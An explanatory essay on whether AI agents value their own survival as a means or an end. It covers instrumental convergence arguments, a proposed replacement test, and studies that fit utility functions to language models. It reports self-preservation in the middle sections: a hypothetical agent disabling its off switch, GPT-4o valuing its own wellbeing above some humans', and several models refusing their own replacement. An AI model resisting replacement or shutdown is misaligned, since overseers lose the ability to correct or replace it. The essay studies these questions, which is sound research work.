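An agent can have a reason to protect itself and still not do so, because protecting itself may require giving up something it values more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

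In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that agents usually have more than one goal. He uses himself as an example: money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot lacks such scruples only because its utility function contains nothing but chess. Thorstad mainly disputes the prediction that artificial agents will seize power from humanity. That prediction requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

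Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a theorem. In the best-known attempt, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and his colleagues treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. Their result is that, in a certain sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Turner later argued that trained systems need not want reward.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. In 18 of them, the agent can reach the outcome with the highest utility only by staying on, so three quarters of these utility functions favour staying on.

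The example counts possible utility functions, but neither design nor training produces functions at random. Being switched off is also a single outcome in the example, whereas an agent that cares about a forest will rank many futures in which the agent no longer exists, depending on what happens to the trees.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires concern everything that might happen in the world, including after her own end, and he assigns the strength of each desire at random. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act averages over many outcomes and so tends to be middling, while an act with one sure outcome is more often the best or the worst available.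 This bias need not favour survival, since keeping Sia alive may leave more to chance than ending her life if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent.

A defender of Bostrom can object that survival is useful because it lets an agent choose again, which looking at a single choice leaves out. Gallow also considers sequences of choices, and finds one bias towards acts that give Sia more choices later and another towards preserving her desires. He says the first bias overlaps with self-preservation in some decisions but is not the same thing. The overlap seems large in many ordinary cases, since a switched-off agent has no more choices. But the first bias only makes some acts more likely than they would be by chance, and a strong enough desire about the outcome can outweigh it.

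Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its goals. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The argument is strongest for an agent with a single long-term goal, an easy way to defend itself and nobody else to carry on its work. The last condition also provides a way to test whether the agent values its survival as a means or as an end.

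### The replacement test

Suppose an agent cares only about how many trees are saved, and it saves 100 a year while it runs. If someone switches it off, no trees will be saved. If its engineers replace it with a better system that has the same goal, the new system will save 150 a year. The agent will resist being switched off but welcome being replaced, although both end its operation. The paperclip machine that would rather be melted down for its steel has the same kind of preferences.

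Now suppose the agent also values its own survival for its own sake. We can write its utility for a year as

u = T + kS,

where T is the number of trees saved, S is 1 if the agent is still running and 0 if it isn't, and k is the number of trees that a year of its own survival is worth to it. It will resist replacement if 100 + k is greater than 150, so if k is above 50.

| What happens | Trees saved | u if k = 0 | u if k = 20 | u if k = 80 |
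|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps running | 100 | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Someone switches it off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A better system with the same goal replaces it | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| It keeps running with a new goal and saves no trees | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three agents resist the off switch, so we cannot infer anything about k from that resistance. Only the third resists replacement. We can therefore test an agent by offering it a change that ends its operation but serves its other goals better. An agent that values survival only as a means should accept, so one that refuses may value survival as an end.

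Varying the offer gives a more precise answer, just as varying the chance of A located Maria's utility for B. The second agent accepts a successor that saves 150 trees but would reject one that saves 110. In general, an agent is indifferent when the successor saves 100 + k trees. The last row offers another check, because an agent that values only trees and judges by its present goal is indifferent between being switched off and having its goal changed so that it saves no trees, while an agent with any positive k would rather keep running with the changed goal.

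An agent's refusal to be replaced is evidence that self-preservation is a final goal only if other explanations can be ruled out. The agent may doubt that its successor has the same goal. If it thinks the probability is q, and that a successor with another goal would save no trees, it expects the successor to save 150q trees, and it should refuse whenever q is below two thirds. Omohundro expects such doubts even among copies of one system, because each will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A tester would need to give the agent good evidence about the successor's goal and see whether the agent stops refusing. An agent that maximises its own reward signal might also refuse because its successor's rewards would not reach its own sensor.

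Acceptance can also mislead, because the agent may regard its successor as itself. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself and change bodies, so for some artificial agents survival might consist largely in their goals continuing. To test whether an agent has survival in this sense as a final goal, we could offer to switch it off and protect 150 trees with a fence instead of a successor. The agent that values only trees will accept the fence as readily as the successor.

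An agent may even accept the off switch because it expects the switch to save more trees. Suppose it thinks its new pest treatment has an 80% chance of saving 100 trees and a 20% chance of killing 200, and that the rangers will switch it off in time if and only if the treatment would do harm. It expects a net gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 trees if it disables the switch, and 0.8 × 100 = 80 trees if it leaves the switch working.

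Even a large k would not make the agent self-interested. The third agent still cares about trees and would accept a successor that saved 200. Survival is also different from wellbeing. A patient in constant pain may live longer without being better off, and even rational egoism does not require him to stay alive no matter what.

In very simple settings, researchers can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent pursues survival as an end or as a means. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, a 2026 study, tested agents moving around a grid of 100 squares. Some maximised the time they stayed alive, while others maximised a task reward and needed to survive to get it. The study's method identified every agent correctly from records of 100 steps, while a standard neural-network method identified 72%. The researchers knew the right answers because they had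 built the agents and set their goals. Nobody specifies a language model's goals in this way, so researchers have to infer them from its choices.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. Each outcome was a short description. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model's answer can change from one repetition to the next and with the order.

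They then looked for utilities that would best account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

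The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, preferences were circular for fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

To see how models weigh one individual's wellbeing against another's, Mazeika and colleagues expressed wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. For each individual, they fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of years, and calculated how many years for one individual were worth as much as a given number for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AI systems' wellbeing above that of some humans. The researchers call GPT-4o "selfish" on this evidence.

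That may be fair in ordinary speech, since we might call a person selfish for valuing a year of their own healthy life as much as several of a neighbour's. But the exchange rate also implies that GPT-4o's choices give the neighbour some weight, so its fitted utility is not that of an agent with only one final goal. We also can't tell from the rate why GPT-4o's own wellbeing has the weight it does. The model may favour being in good condition because it could then help more users, just as the first tree agent favours staying on.

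Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not indicate that present models actively resist such changes. The result also does not show whether the models value their current preferences as a means or as an end.

### Doubts about wording and stability

A fitted utility is only as reliable as the questions used to estimate it. A model that learned from human writing may take "you" in "You receive a pet parrot" to mean a person, and answer as a person would. A model that always answers "A" will seem indifferent once researchers swap the order of the options, although it may not have compared them. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny, when asked directly, that it values people in some countries more than in others, even though its many separate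 choices imply otherwise. They trust the choices, but the direct answer is arguably part of the model's behaviour too.

Another difficulty is that this method infers the distances between the numbers from how consistently the model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from gambles. The tree agent would choose 101 trees over 100 every time, so the method would put a large gap between them relative to the random variation, even though the agent would risk very little to save the extra tree. The lottery results partly resolve this difficulty, because they suggest that the two kinds of distance agree better in larger models.

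Exchange rates are especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose the curves for two individuals have the same slope a, and their constants b differ by 1. If a is 1, one year for the favoured individual is worth e¹ (about 2.7) years for the other. If a is 0.25, it is worth e⁴ (about 55) years.

The evidence is mixed on whether fitted utilities predict what a model does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. A later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities in much the same way, using around 9,000 forced choices for a typical set of outcomes and presenting every sampled pair in both orders. It reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. If a model picks an outcome in forced choices but does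 not work harder to bring it about, its answers are weak evidence of a goal.

### Models that judge their own replacement

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that shutdown experiments cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenarios provoke. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the replacement test. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented reports comparing a system in use with a possible successor that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every report twice, once when told it was the existing system and once when told it was the successor.

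A model might reasonably reject a small improvement because switching is troublesome, but it should then reject it whether its role is the old system or the new one. The researchers counted how often a model kept the old system when given that role but switched to the new system when given the other. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The figure was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

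These reversals became rarer as the successor's advantage grew. A simple model of the choice explains why. Suppose switching is justified only by a gain of more than 1.5 points, and the language model adds 1 point in favour of whichever system it is supposed to be. It will then favour switching only if the gain exceeds 2.5 points when it is the old system, or 0.5 points when it is the successor. Its two choices will therefore conflict when the gain is between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

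The researchers also had models compare the systems as outsiders. Models playing the successor generally agreed with the outsider's verdicts, but the most biased models did not when they played the old system. The bias therefore came mainly from refusing replacement rather than from seeking promotion.

Wording made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of reversals for two versions of Qwen3-30B, the second of which reasons at length before it answers.

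| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues infer from the third row that models resist a break in their identity. But the result could also arise because a fine-tuned successor seems easier to install. If the trouble of switching fell from 1.5 points to 0.5 in the example above, the verdicts would conflict only for gains of up to 1.5 points, even if the model's bias towards itself stayed the same. The reasoning version's results without added wording also had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so some of the differences in its column may be noise.

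A low score also has more than one explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with weaker test results, so it may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the evidence. A high score may come from role-play, since a model told that it is the existing system may argue for that system as a barrister argues for a client. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not the motives behind them. An experimenter could learn more about the motives by stating the system's goal, guaranteeing that the successor shares it, and varying how much more the successor would achieve.

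### What fitted utilities leave out about feeling

With better questions, a fitted utility could show how much weight a model's choices give to its own survival, and whether that weight remains when survival serves no other goal. It would not show that the model feels anything, since on the behaviourist reading a system without feelings could have the same utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict the fitted utilities from the networks' internal activity. This is some evidence that a model represents a ranking of outcomes rather than just producing answers that happen to fit one. But the tree agent would also need to represent a ranking, and it could do so without enjoying the forest.

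Negative utilities are not evidence of suffering either, because the zero point is also a convention. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets it at the average utility of each group of outcomes. When GPT-4o chooses more years of wellbeing for itself, the experimenters wrote the phrase, and the model can rank it above other options whether or not it has any wellbeing.
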